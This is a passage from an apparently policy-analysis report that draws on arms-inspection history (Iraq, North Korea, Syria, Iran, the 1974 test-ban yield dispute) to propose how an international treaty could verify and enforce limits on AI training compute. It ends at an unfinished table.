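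Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost a war. Its acceptance was the condition for the formal cease-fire, as the UN Security Council confirmed in April 1991. Kelley judges that the inspectors had far more rights than anyone else in nuclear disarmament since Germany in 1945. No government is likely to grant such rights over its data centres in peacetime, so Iraq is best read as an upper limit on what access clauses can achieve. Even with these rights, inspectors needed four years to get Iraq to admit the scope of its biological weapons programme, and it did so only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons industry, defected to Jordan in August 1995.

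### Resolution 715: monitoring without an end date

In October 1991 the UN Security Council approved plans for long-term monitoring in Resolution 715. UNSCOM and the IAEA had to watch the factories, laboratories and military sites where Iraq could make banned weapons again, using cameras, sensors, aircraft and unannounced visits. The Council wanted reports at least every six months and a system for tracking relevant sales to Iraq. The plans set no end date, so nobody had to judge when monitoring was complete. Iraq objected to the obligation as a whole and did not accept it until late 1993, which delayed monitoring under the resolution by two years.

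UNSCOM assumed that Iraq would first disclose and give up everything, so it designed its monitoring to check that Iraq was not starting again and left the search for old weapons to separate teams. When Iraq failed to finish the first stage, the two jobs ran side by side, with no rule for when one should take priority over the other.

The monitoring itself seems to have worked. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq ran some secret missile projects in 1992 and 1993, halted them once the monitoring system was fully operating, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it. This may be the most encouraging part of the Iraqi record for training compute, since an inspectorate would spend most of its time on such monitoring.

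### The 1998 memorandum and Resolution 1154: special rules for palaces

After Kamel's defection, Iraq admitted in a letter that it had run a dedicated effort to hide weapons and documents. UNSCOM then began to investigate that effort. In March 1997 one of its teams inspected 17 sites, most of them belonging to the Special Republican Guard and the security services, which also protected the regime. Over the following months Iraq refused to work with American inspectors, expelled them, and alleged that UNSCOM was serving other purposes.

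The Council was also becoming less united. In October 1997 China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained on a resolution that threatened to restrict the travel of Iraqi officials.

Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, signed a memorandum of understanding with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, in Baghdad on 23 February 1998. The memorandum created special procedures for eight "presidential sites" with a total area of about 31.5 square kilometres. UN surveyors mapped the perimeters that Iraq indicated. UNSCOM and the IAEA still decided when to enter and what to look for, but at least two senior diplomats had to accompany each team, observe whether both sides acted in good faith, and report any concerns.

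In the memorandum, Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate concerns" about "national security, sovereignty and dignity". These promises were in tension, and either side could cite the one it preferred. The Council endorsed the memorandum unanimously in Resolution 1154 and warned that any violation would have the "severest consequences" for Iraq, but it did not say what these would be or who would decide that a violation had occurred.

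Iraq suspended its cooperation on disarmament on 5 August, less than six months after signing. The Council condemned this in September and cancelled its next review of sanctions. Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October. On 16 December UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing without a new vote in the Council. Kelley writes that American bombing convinced Iraq to throw the inspectors out, but Iraq had stopped cooperating six weeks earlier. The bombing may well explain why Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

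Kelley's lesson is that inspectors who give away a right struggle to recover it. The exemption for the palaces lasted until November 2002. Under a compute mandate, governments will want similar special rules for military and intelligence data centres. If drafters have to grant them, they should list the sites, fix their perimeters independently, and cap the number of chips that a state may keep there. Otherwise a state could move a forbidden training run into an exempt building.

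### Resolution 1284: the "key remaining disarmament tasks"

A panel of experts led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the collapsed inspection effort early in 1999. It proposed merging the two jobs that UNSCOM had kept separate, so that inspectors would continue investigating old weapons as part of stronger monitoring. In December the Council adopted this idea in Resolution 1284 and replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

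This time the Council tried to define an endpoint. UNMOVIC and the IAEA each had 60 days from starting work in Iraq to draw up a programme for the Council's approval. Each programme had to include the "key remaining disarmament tasks", and what each task required of Iraq had to be "clearly defined and precise". If Iraq cooperated "in all respects" and made progress on the tasks for 120 days after the inspectors reported that monitoring was fully operational, the Council intended to suspend the civilian sanctions for a renewable period of 120 days.

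Several of these words made the offer weaker than it seemed. Refusing inspectors entry even once could count as a failure to cooperate "in all respects". The Council expressed only a non-binding "intention" to suspend sanctions, and left their permanent end to the unclear test in Resolution 687. If the head of UNMOVIC or the IAEA reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day after the report unless the Council decided otherwise, and any permanent member could veto such a decision.

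China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, and Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors until September 2002. The list of tasks was therefore not ready for years. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, presented a draft to the Council on 19 March 2003, after his inspectors had left Iraq and hours before the invasion.

It's hard to say how much of this delay the text caused. Iraq could have let the inspectors in and obtained its list within months. But a government that doubted it would ever get its reward had little reason to try, and the text did nothing to remove that doubt.

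### Resolution 1441: a "final opportunity"

The Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002, while American troops were gathering in the region. It decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach", meaning a violation serious enough to undermine the cease-fire terms, but gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes. UNMOVIC and the IAEA had to start work within 45 days and report 60 days later. The Council set no date by which Iraq had to finish.

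The Council abolished the special procedures for the presidential sites and gave the inspectors new powers. They could question people in private or abroad, demand the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programmes, and freeze a site by banning all movement around it. For a compute inspectorate, the equivalent of a freeze would be an order to preserve logs and leave the chips and storage untouched.

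The inspectors had to report any interference or failure to comply. The Council would then "convene immediately" and "consider the situation". It recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences". Three disputes followed from this wording:

- The Council defined a further material breach as false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully. A lawyer could argue that a false declaration was enough, or that it wasn't.
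- The text provides for the Council to assess a breach, but doesn't say whether a state could declare one itself.
- The Council had to "consider" the situation, and it was unclear whether states had to wait for it to decide anything.

On the day of the vote, China, France and Russia issued a joint statement that the resolution "excludes any automaticity in the use of force". They noted that the United States and Britain had confirmed this, and concluded that the Council would have to take a position on any reported breach. In March 2003 the United States and Britain gave up seeking a second resolution and invaded. They argued that Iraq's breach had revived the authority to use force the Council had granted in 1990. This argument had some basis in the text, since Resolution 1441 mentions that earlier authority in its preamble.

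The ambiguity probably explains why fifteen governments voted for the same text. It got the inspectors back into Iraq but left the largest question for the strongest states to settle by themselves.

### Why there was no agreed finish line

By 1999 the inspectors had accounted for 817 (99.8%) of the 819 longer-range missiles Iraq had imported, and about 163 (78%) of the 210 conventional warheads it had declared for them. They still lacked evidence to account for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas and about 500 aerial bombs. Governments could therefore argue for ending sanctions by citing the missiles, or for keeping them by citing the shells, without misstating the facts.

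The totals were uncertain as well. The Amorim panel noted that UNSCOM's accounts of the main chemical weapons items rested on figures that Iraq had declared and UNSCOM had not fully verified. If Iraq had declared too little, inspectors could have accounted for everything it declared and still missed weapons. Each time Iraq admitted to another lie, inspectors had to reopen questions they had settled. Some of their suspicions about what Iraq still had later turned out to be wrong.

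The panel accepted that no country-wide search can prove the absence of things that are easy to hide. It wrote that how much uncertainty to tolerate was "a policy judgement", which was the Council's to make, but the Council never made it. Its members disagreed about what sanctions were for. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had complied on weapons. In UNMOVIC's view, Iraq seems to have concluded that sanctions would stay however much it cooperated. Tariq Aziz had complained as early as 1994 that there was no date for lifting them.

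A compute mandate could avoid part of this by stating how much unexplained computing is acceptable. The limit should be an absolute amount, because a percentage that seems strict at one site may be far too generous for a country. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors tolerated a gap of 1% at that cluster, 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP could go unexplained, far below a threshold of 10²⁵. Across a hundred such clusters, the same 1% would add up to 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eight times the threshold, although a cheat would have trouble combining scraps of time from that many clusters.

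The mandate would also have to specify who closes an investigation and what new evidence is needed to reopen it. A state that has answered the listed questions should know that they will stay closed unless new evidence emerges.

### North Korea: a special inspection refused

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1992. The IAEA's analysis of samples soon suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.

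The IAEA then followed its text almost exactly. Its Board called on North Korea to grant access immediately. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and China and Pakistan still abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production. The deal postponed inspection of the disputed sites until late in a project to build North Korea new reactors. The project collapsed before reaching that stage, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

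According to Kelley, the IAEA has used special inspections only in this case and in Romania in 1992. In his view, the agency has in practice forfeited the right to them. It prefers "transparency visits", which both sides can describe as voluntary, because a formal demand can set off a crisis with a sovereign state.

The inspection provisions worked in North Korea's case. The IAEA spotted a discrepancy, asked for access, and found the country in breach when it refused. The exit clause was weaker because it gave North Korea a lawful way to withdraw while the request was still open. A treaty on training compute could delay any withdrawal until inspectors have completed the visits they requested before the state gave notice. A state could still refuse inspectors entry to a data centre, but the refusal would remain a breach of the treaty.

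### Syria: establishing use without naming the user

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during its civil war. After reports of further attacks, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to determine whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons. The mission had no mandate to identify who had used them, so in 2015 the Security Council created a joint body of the UN and the OPCW to do so. It blamed several attacks on the Syrian government and others on the Islamic State group. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the joint body's mandate in late 2017.

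For some months, inspectors could confirm that chlorine or sarin had killed people in a Syrian town but could not name the attacker, even if their evidence pointed to one. In June 2018 a special session of the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to have its secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons. Russia objected that this went beyond the Convention. In April 2020 the team created for this work reported that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the member states suspended Syria's voting rights.

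Syria is the clearest case of a mandate that failed because of its wording, since changing the wording changed what the inspectors produced while the main governments' positions stayed much the same. The supporters of attribution also found a forum in which no state had a veto. The result was modest, because losing voting rights at the OPCW is a mild penalty for using nerve gas.

The distinction between what was done and who did it would also matter for compute. Many developers rent their chips, so inspectors might establish that someone had trained a model above the threshold in a particular data centre but lack the authority to ask which customer did it or whether a government had paid. A mandate should require inspectors to identify the developer and give them the right to see contracts and customer records.

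### Iran: no access after an attack

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons by the end of that month. Iran suspended cooperation. It later allowed some visits to undamaged sites, but kept inspectors out of the bombed ones and supplied no updated reports on its nuclear material. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 and voted on 9 September to report it to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions.

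The IAEA can't verify some material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council on 27 October that inspectors had been available for many months to return, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. They were working only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". That is reasonable for a collapsed tunnel, but it does not explain why Iran, as Grossi told the Council, also withheld access to facilities that had not been attacked, or why it could not send an updated report. President Masoud Pezeshkian has since said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran now treats access as something to bargain with.

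Iran, Russia and China also claimed that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Their claim is weak, because the model safeguards agreement lets the Board make a referral when verification fails, without proof that Iran had moved the uranium. The drafters placed the burden of proof well, and the Board used the clause as they intended.

The referral still came more than 14 months after the inspectors' withdrawal. At the October meeting, the Council had to vote even on its agenda, which it adopted by 11 votes to 2, with Russia and China opposed. They could not veto that procedural decision, but they can veto sanctions, and the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely. In the nearly 16 months between the withdrawal and that meeting, the cluster in the earlier example could have completed five 90-day training runs.

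### Finding a breach and acting on it

One way to separate the effects of bad wording from those of weak political will is to compare cases where one changed and the other stayed roughly the same. The wording changed in the Syrian decision of 2018, while Iraq and Iran are cases where political will changed. Iraq had owed inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" access since 1991, but it cooperated extensively with nuclear inspections only in 2003, when, in Kelley's account, it was trying to hold off an invasion. After the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. When the Board made a similar referral in 2026, the Council was too divided to follow it up.

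South Africa cooperated with inspectors, and it was easier to verify under a thin mandate than an unwilling state was under the strongest mandate on record. It had secretly built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and in 1993 it invited the IAEA to check. The inspectors had no Security Council mandate and agreed not to ask about the military delivery systems. Even so, according to Kelley, the extent of the dismantlement was clear within six months.

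Political circumstances differed in each of these cases, so they can't be used to calculate how often a given clause works. The 2026 referral of Iran, unlike the one in 2006, followed an American and Israeli attack on its nuclear sites and came when relations between the great powers were far worse. Iraq in 2003 faced military force as well as a Security Council resolution. None of the four states that resisted had a veto in the Security Council, which matters for AI because the United States and China both have one. No inspectorate has ever reported a permanent member to the Council for a breach of this kind.

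Drafters can narrow the gap between a finding and a response by specifying what happens if the Security Council deadlocks. Resolution 687 kept sanctions on Iraq in place in that case, and the five-day clause of Resolution 1284 would have restored them after a suspension. Iraq never reached the stage where that clause applied, but the Council included a similar one in its resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal reported a serious violation, the earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and Britain triggered this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

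A compute treaty could work the same way. For example, an adverse report could suspend chip exports to a party unless the members voted to continue them. This would get around the veto, but a mistaken report could then trigger a suspension. It also would not necessarily give inspectors access. A year after the sanctions returned, the IAEA still could not verify Iran's uranium.

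## Case histories: evidence that was misread

Even when a strong mandate gives inspectors access to the evidence, governments can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Before the invasion of March 2003, Iraq could not account for thousands of munitions, had tried to buy tubes that might serve in a uranium centrifuge, and had obstructed inspectors for years. Many governments wrongly concluded from these facts that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. Katzman (2004) reported in *Iraq*, a briefing for the US Congress, that American teams had made only minor finds of actual weapons after eighteen months of searching.

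American officials had made a related mistake in the 1980s, when they misread reliable seismic readings and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit on nuclear tests. That dispute is probably the closest precedent for a threshold on training compute, because it was about a single number that nobody could measure exactly.

### Gaps in Iraq's accounts

Inspectors checked Iraq's weapons with a material balance, which is a subtraction:

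unaccounted for = made or imported − used − shown to have been destroyed

The result is positive if the state still has weapons, if it destroyed some without keeping proof, or if one of the other figures is wrong.

In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed weapons from a hidden reserve that included two-thirds of its operational missiles and more than half of its chemical weapons. It could not produce adequate records of the destruction, so a large part of the account depended on statements by a government that had admitted to lying.

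Some of the gaps were only disagreements between estimates. Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* gives an overall shortfall of 5,629 for chemical and biological items. One entry is a shortfall of 660 sarin-filled rockets, which is the difference between the 4,660 Iraq said it had lost in the 1991 war and UNSCOM's figure of 4,000. Two estimates of wartime losses can easily differ by that much even if no rockets were hidden.

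The American and British governments treated unaccounted-for material as weapons that Iraq still had. Blix, at UNMOVIC, was more careful. He told the Security Council in February 2003 that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and that nobody should conclude too quickly that it existed, or rule it out. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had lost essentially all of its capability in such weapons in 1991.

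The suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had admitted to large-scale uranium enrichment only after the IAEA seized parts of the equipment in the summer of 1991. The error was to count the missing records as further evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq would have lacked proof of destruction whether it had hidden its weapons or destroyed them hastily and in secret, so the missing records did little to show which it had done.

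### The aluminium tubes

In June 2001 foreign authorities stopped a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes bound for Iraq. The tubes were 81 millimetres in diameter and about 900 millimetres long. The UN's monitoring plan for Iraq listed tubes like these as possible rotors, the strong, precisely made cylinders in which a centrifuge spins uranium gas.

In an October 2002 estimate, the CIA and most other US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely. The IAEA investigated in Iraq, and in March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq intended to use the tubes for anything except rockets.

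Iraq did have an 81-millimetre rocket, copied from an Italian one. The suspicion rested on details of the order that seemed excessive for such a crude weapon. Iraqi officials later gave the Iraq Survey Group an explanation for each of them:

| What analysts saw | Why it suggested centrifuges | What Iraqi officials said after the war |
|---|---|---|
| The tolerance for a finished tube's mass had tightened from ±150 grams to ±30 | Rockets fired in barrages did not seem to need such precision | A 17-member committee set the new figure in 2000 to make an inaccurate rocket more consistent |
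| The walls had to be uniform to 0.05 mm | Uneven walls would unbalance a rotor | Staff asked for twice the precision they needed, so that the tubes would pass military inspection after machining |
| The supplier had to coat the tubes and pack them with great care | The buyer seemed to have a delicate use in mind | German tubes bought in the 1980s had corroded in outdoor storage, which had angered the head of military industry |
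| Senior officials took an interest | A nuclear programme would have national priority | The army already had launchers and kept asking for rockets |

These accounts came from people with an obvious reason to deny a nuclear purpose, and they did not always agree. The Iraq Survey Group also found facts that didn't fit them. In late 2002 Iraq began making its own tubes to looser tolerances, at about 50 a day, and in January 2003 the army accepted rockets made from them. So the rockets had never needed the precision that Iraq was still seeking abroad. Iraq had also incorrectly told the IAEA in writing that rockets made from the original tubes met the new standard.

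The centrifuge explanation had bigger problems. Staff in Iraq's pre-1991 centrifuge programme had taken two and a half years to understand a working foreign design. The programme's former head said he would have hesitated "a million times" before changing the size of the machine, and doubted that anyone in Iraq could have redesigned it around an 81-millimetre rotor. The survey found no sign that anybody had tried. It concluded that rockets "best explained" the purchases and attributed the excessive precision mostly to bureaucratic momentum.

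That was the right kind of judgement, because it compared two explanations and identified what the better one left unexplained. The American majority had mainly asked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. They probably could, with difficulty, but that is weak evidence of what the buyer wanted. Inspectors of data centres will meet similar cases. An operator may buy faster links between its chips than its declared work requires because it plans a secret training run, or because it copied the order from its last building.

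### Obstruction

Iraq had reasons other than concealment for keeping inspectors out, but many officials thought its behaviour proved it was hiding something. They reasoned that a state with nothing to hide would have let the inspectors look.

The units that guarded sensitive sites also guarded Saddam Hussein, and knowledge of their routines would have helped anyone planning to kill him. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The Iraq Survey Group called Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, the "pre-eminent motivator" of Saddam's policy on these weapons. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had refused to readmit inspectors because he was more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American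 reaction. His account deserves some caution because he was a prisoner explaining himself after the fact, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

Iraq also had something to hide. Saddam had ordered officials to preserve nuclear documents, and the government moved many of the programme's scientists to military industry, where they could keep their skills. Several senior Iraqis told the survey they had assumed Saddam would restart the programme once sanctions ended. The officials who read the obstruction as bad faith were therefore right, but they were wrong to take it as proof that Iraq had banned weapons.

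A government might keep inspectors out of a data centre because its intelligence service works there, or because it doesn't want a rival to learn how far behind it is. This strengthens the case for making refusal of access a breach in itself. Member states could then respond to the refusal without guessing what was inside.

### How sure the inspectors could be in 2003

The inspectors came out of the war with a much better record than the intelligence agencies. Their admirers often make the stronger claim that the inspectors had verified Iraq's disarmament before the invasion. Kelley writes that by 2003 the IAEA was able to document thoroughly that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind.

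Inspectors in Iraq could give only limited assurance in early 2003. In March, after three months of renewed inspections, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence "to date" of a revived nuclear programme. UNMOVIC was still listing unresolved questions about chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. The Iraq Survey Group could later say more because it could search an occupied country freely and interrogate the officials who had run the programmes. It also found two cases in which enrichment scientists had kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, in the hope of resuming the work. The inspectors had been right about the nuclear programme, even though these materials had been hidden from them.

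The nuclear finding was the strongest, since enriching uranium takes large plants and specialised imports, while a small stock of germs fits in a refrigerator. Similarly, an inspectorate of training compute could report with some confidence on clusters of 10,000 chips, but with very little on copies of a model's weights. It would have to state its confidence in each finding separately, because readers given a single verdict on a whole country tend to apply the best-supported finding to everything else.

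### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments pledged to observe it from 1976, though neither ratified it until 1990. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests using earthquake-monitoring stations outside the Soviet Union.

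Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe the method. An explosion sends out compression waves, and the stations convert the recorded motion into a magnitude:

magnitude = log₁₀(A / T) + C

Here A is the largest wave in the first few seconds, T is the duration of one wave cycle, and C corrects for distance. A second formula links magnitude to yield:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield) + bias correction

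Scientists found the constants a and b from explosions of known yield, which for the United States meant its own tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the wave, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a bigger signal from Kazakhstan, and using the Nevada formula without a correction will overestimate its yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987) gave the same geological explanation in *Physics Today* during the dispute.

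Independent estimates put the bias at about 0.35 magnitude units. The values of a and b that the United States used are classified, but with an illustrative b of 0.8, this bias would multiply the estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 410 kilotons.

American scientists had known of the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons. Even so, when the treaty's 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests far above it. The centre's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data indicated, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. In the illustration, half the correction brings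 the 410 kilotons down to about 250, which still looks like a violation. Later reviews raised the correction in steps. For most of the 1980s, the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken the limit.

Critics of the treaty considered the correction itself scandalous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, making apparent 300-kiloton tests legal. The timing did look convenient, but the Alaskan explosion came nine years before the treaty, and measurements of heat flow and wave speed under Nevada supported the correction without using any Soviet test. There would have been less reason for suspicion if the two governments had agreed on the formula before either had results to defend.

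The critics also pointed out that the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the signing, but the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site.

Even with a good correction, the estimates for a few Soviet tests still exceeded 150 kilotons, which is bound to happen when a state tests close to a limit and the measurements scatter. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, allowed for that scatter and found the Soviet results consistent with compliance.

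### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted on-site measurements using a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. They calculate the yield from how fast the cable is crushed. In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear test at its own site, and the other country's scientists measured it there.

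For the test in Kazakhstan, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, obtained 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, using calibration curves worked out beforehand. CORRTEX, the administration's preferred method, put the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, so the United States appeared to have broken the 150-kiloton limit in front of its Soviet guests. American officials, who had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt, reasonably replied that the true yield was below 150 kilotons and the reading was within the method's margin of error.

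The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that seismic stations, once calibrated, would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Both methods would put 95% of their measurements within a factor of 1.3 of the true yield. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but, according to van der Vink and Paine, gave Congress no technical evidence when it asked. In 1990 the US government dropped the word "likely" and wrote only that past evidence "suggested" violations. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

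Van der Vink and Paine blame politics, arguing that the agencies judging whether the treaty was verifiable opposed any further limits on testing and used the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Paine had a side in the argument, since he worked for an environmental group that was setting up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. Still, a Pentagon official who had just left office wrote in 1988 that some in government regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues", because arguing about CORRTEX slowed progress towards a ban.

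The treaty made the dispute harder to end because it required the two sides to exchange data for calibrating their test sites only after ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, and it could not measure them well without the data. The two sides did not exchange the data until 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

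### A compute threshold inside the error range

Suppose that inspectors have confirmed the 10,000 chips and the 90 days in the earlier example, but know only that the run used between 25% and 50% of peak:

- at 25%: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- at 50%: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.50 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls inside this range, and the run crosses it at 38.6% of peak. A government could therefore report either a violation or compliance from the same inspection, depending on whether it was hostile or friendly.

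Inspectors could easily repeat the Nevada mistake. If they had learned from American clusters to expect 40% of peak, and applied that figure to a Chinese cluster whose chips and software reached only 25%, they would report 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that used 1.9 × 10²⁵. Averaging the results of further inspections would reduce random error but not this systematic error, because each inspection would use the same formula.

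Verifying compute is also harder than verifying nuclear tests by seismology in one respect. The Soviet Union could not control how random errors would affect the reading of a given test, so it could not safely plan to cheat within the margin of error. A data-centre operator, however, knows what share of peak performance its cluster reaches and can change it. It could run the cluster slowly during an inspection and at full efficiency after the inspectors left.

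### Remedies

Joint calibration would remove much of this uncertainty. Inspectors and operators would run an agreed job, with a known number of operations, on each main type of chip in each country, and both sides would time it. The inspectors would need engineers who could notice if the operator had slowed the job down, and they would have to repeat the calibration as software improved. The parties should do the first round before ratification, to avoid the problem that arose with the test-ban treaty. Some uncertainty would remain because different models reach different shares of peak performance on the same chips. If calibration narrowed the range to between 35% and 42%, the estimate would still run from 2.7 to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the limit.

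Reports should therefore give error bars and explain what they mean. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The mandate also has to specify how much of the range must lie above the limit for inspectors to find a breach. If the whole range must, inspectors using the 25-to-50% estimate would clear a run that had used 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If any part is enough, they would find a breach by an operator who had used 1.9 × 10²⁵. The mandate could instead set two figures, a lower one that developers must plan to stay under and a higher one that counts as a breach. The test-ban treaty had a rough version of this, an understanding that one or two slight, unintended excesses a year would not be treated as violations.

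The parties should also agree in advance on how to treat missing records. A mandate could class a month without logs as "unverified" and attach fixed consequences, such as closer monitoring of that cluster, without declaring that a secret run took place. Inspectors would report how much computing could fit into the gap, which was about 10²⁵ FLOP for the missing month in the earlier example. Repeated losses would need heavier consequences, or deleting logs would become the least risky way to cheat.

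Finally, inspectors should set out rival explanations in their reports, with the evidence that would distinguish them and any disagreement among themselves, because some legitimate data-centre loads resemble training. In the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes, IAEA inspectors could look for rocket drawings, corroded stock and the absence of a suitable centrifuge design. Recording dissent isn't enough, though. The 2002 American intelligence estimate recorded the disagreement about the tubes, but the majority view still dominated what officials told the public. Listing innocent explanations could also give a guilty operator an excuse, so the mandate should set a deadline for the operator to produce evidence for its explanation.

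## Theory: access, sampling and false alarms

Inspectors can't collect evidence until a state lets them in, but letting them in also reveals some of the state's strengths and weaknesses to its rivals. Political scientists have built a formal model of how a state chooses whether to admit inspectors. Simpler calculations give the number of records inspectors should check, the share of their alarms that will be false, and how quickly they have to work.

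### Why some deals have no acceptable level of inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one that could arm in secret and one that watches it. If the watching state detects the effort, or the arming succeeds and becomes known, the deal collapses. Leaving out a discount for delay, the first state keeps to the deal only if:

(s + d × (1 − s)) × B ≥ s × G − c

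Here s is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. B is the benefit the deal creates, G is what a newly armed state gains compared with being caught, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

As an invented example, suppose B is 10, G is 50 and c is 1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success, the right side is 4 and monitoring has to detect at least 33% of attempts. If the chance is 20%, the right side is 9 and the minimum rises to 87.5%. A state therefore has to monitor its rival more closely if the rival can cheat successfully in less time.

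There is also a limit to how much inspection a deal can allow. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may learn where a base is weak, and beyond some point the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. Suppose the inspected state can safely allow enough access for 60% detection. Any detection rate from 33% to 60% would then work in the first case, but no rate would satisfy both sides in the second. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and show that without it some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal.

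Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed to France how little it had left in its stores. In the first talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. The later talks succeeded partly because American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. They argue that the trade-off also explains why Iraq obstructed inspectors, as its government feared an American-backed overthrow.

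These cases make it credible that the trade-off has blocked real agreements. They do not supply values for the model, because Coe and Vaynman judged the trade-off's severity from what officials said and wrote. Anyone who knows that a negotiation failed may also be inclined to judge the trade-off severe. Nobody has measured the minimum or the maximum for a data centre.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. If inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian uses, they need more access. If the technology is in use throughout the armed forces and the economy, that access exposes more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies on these two dimensions:

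| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
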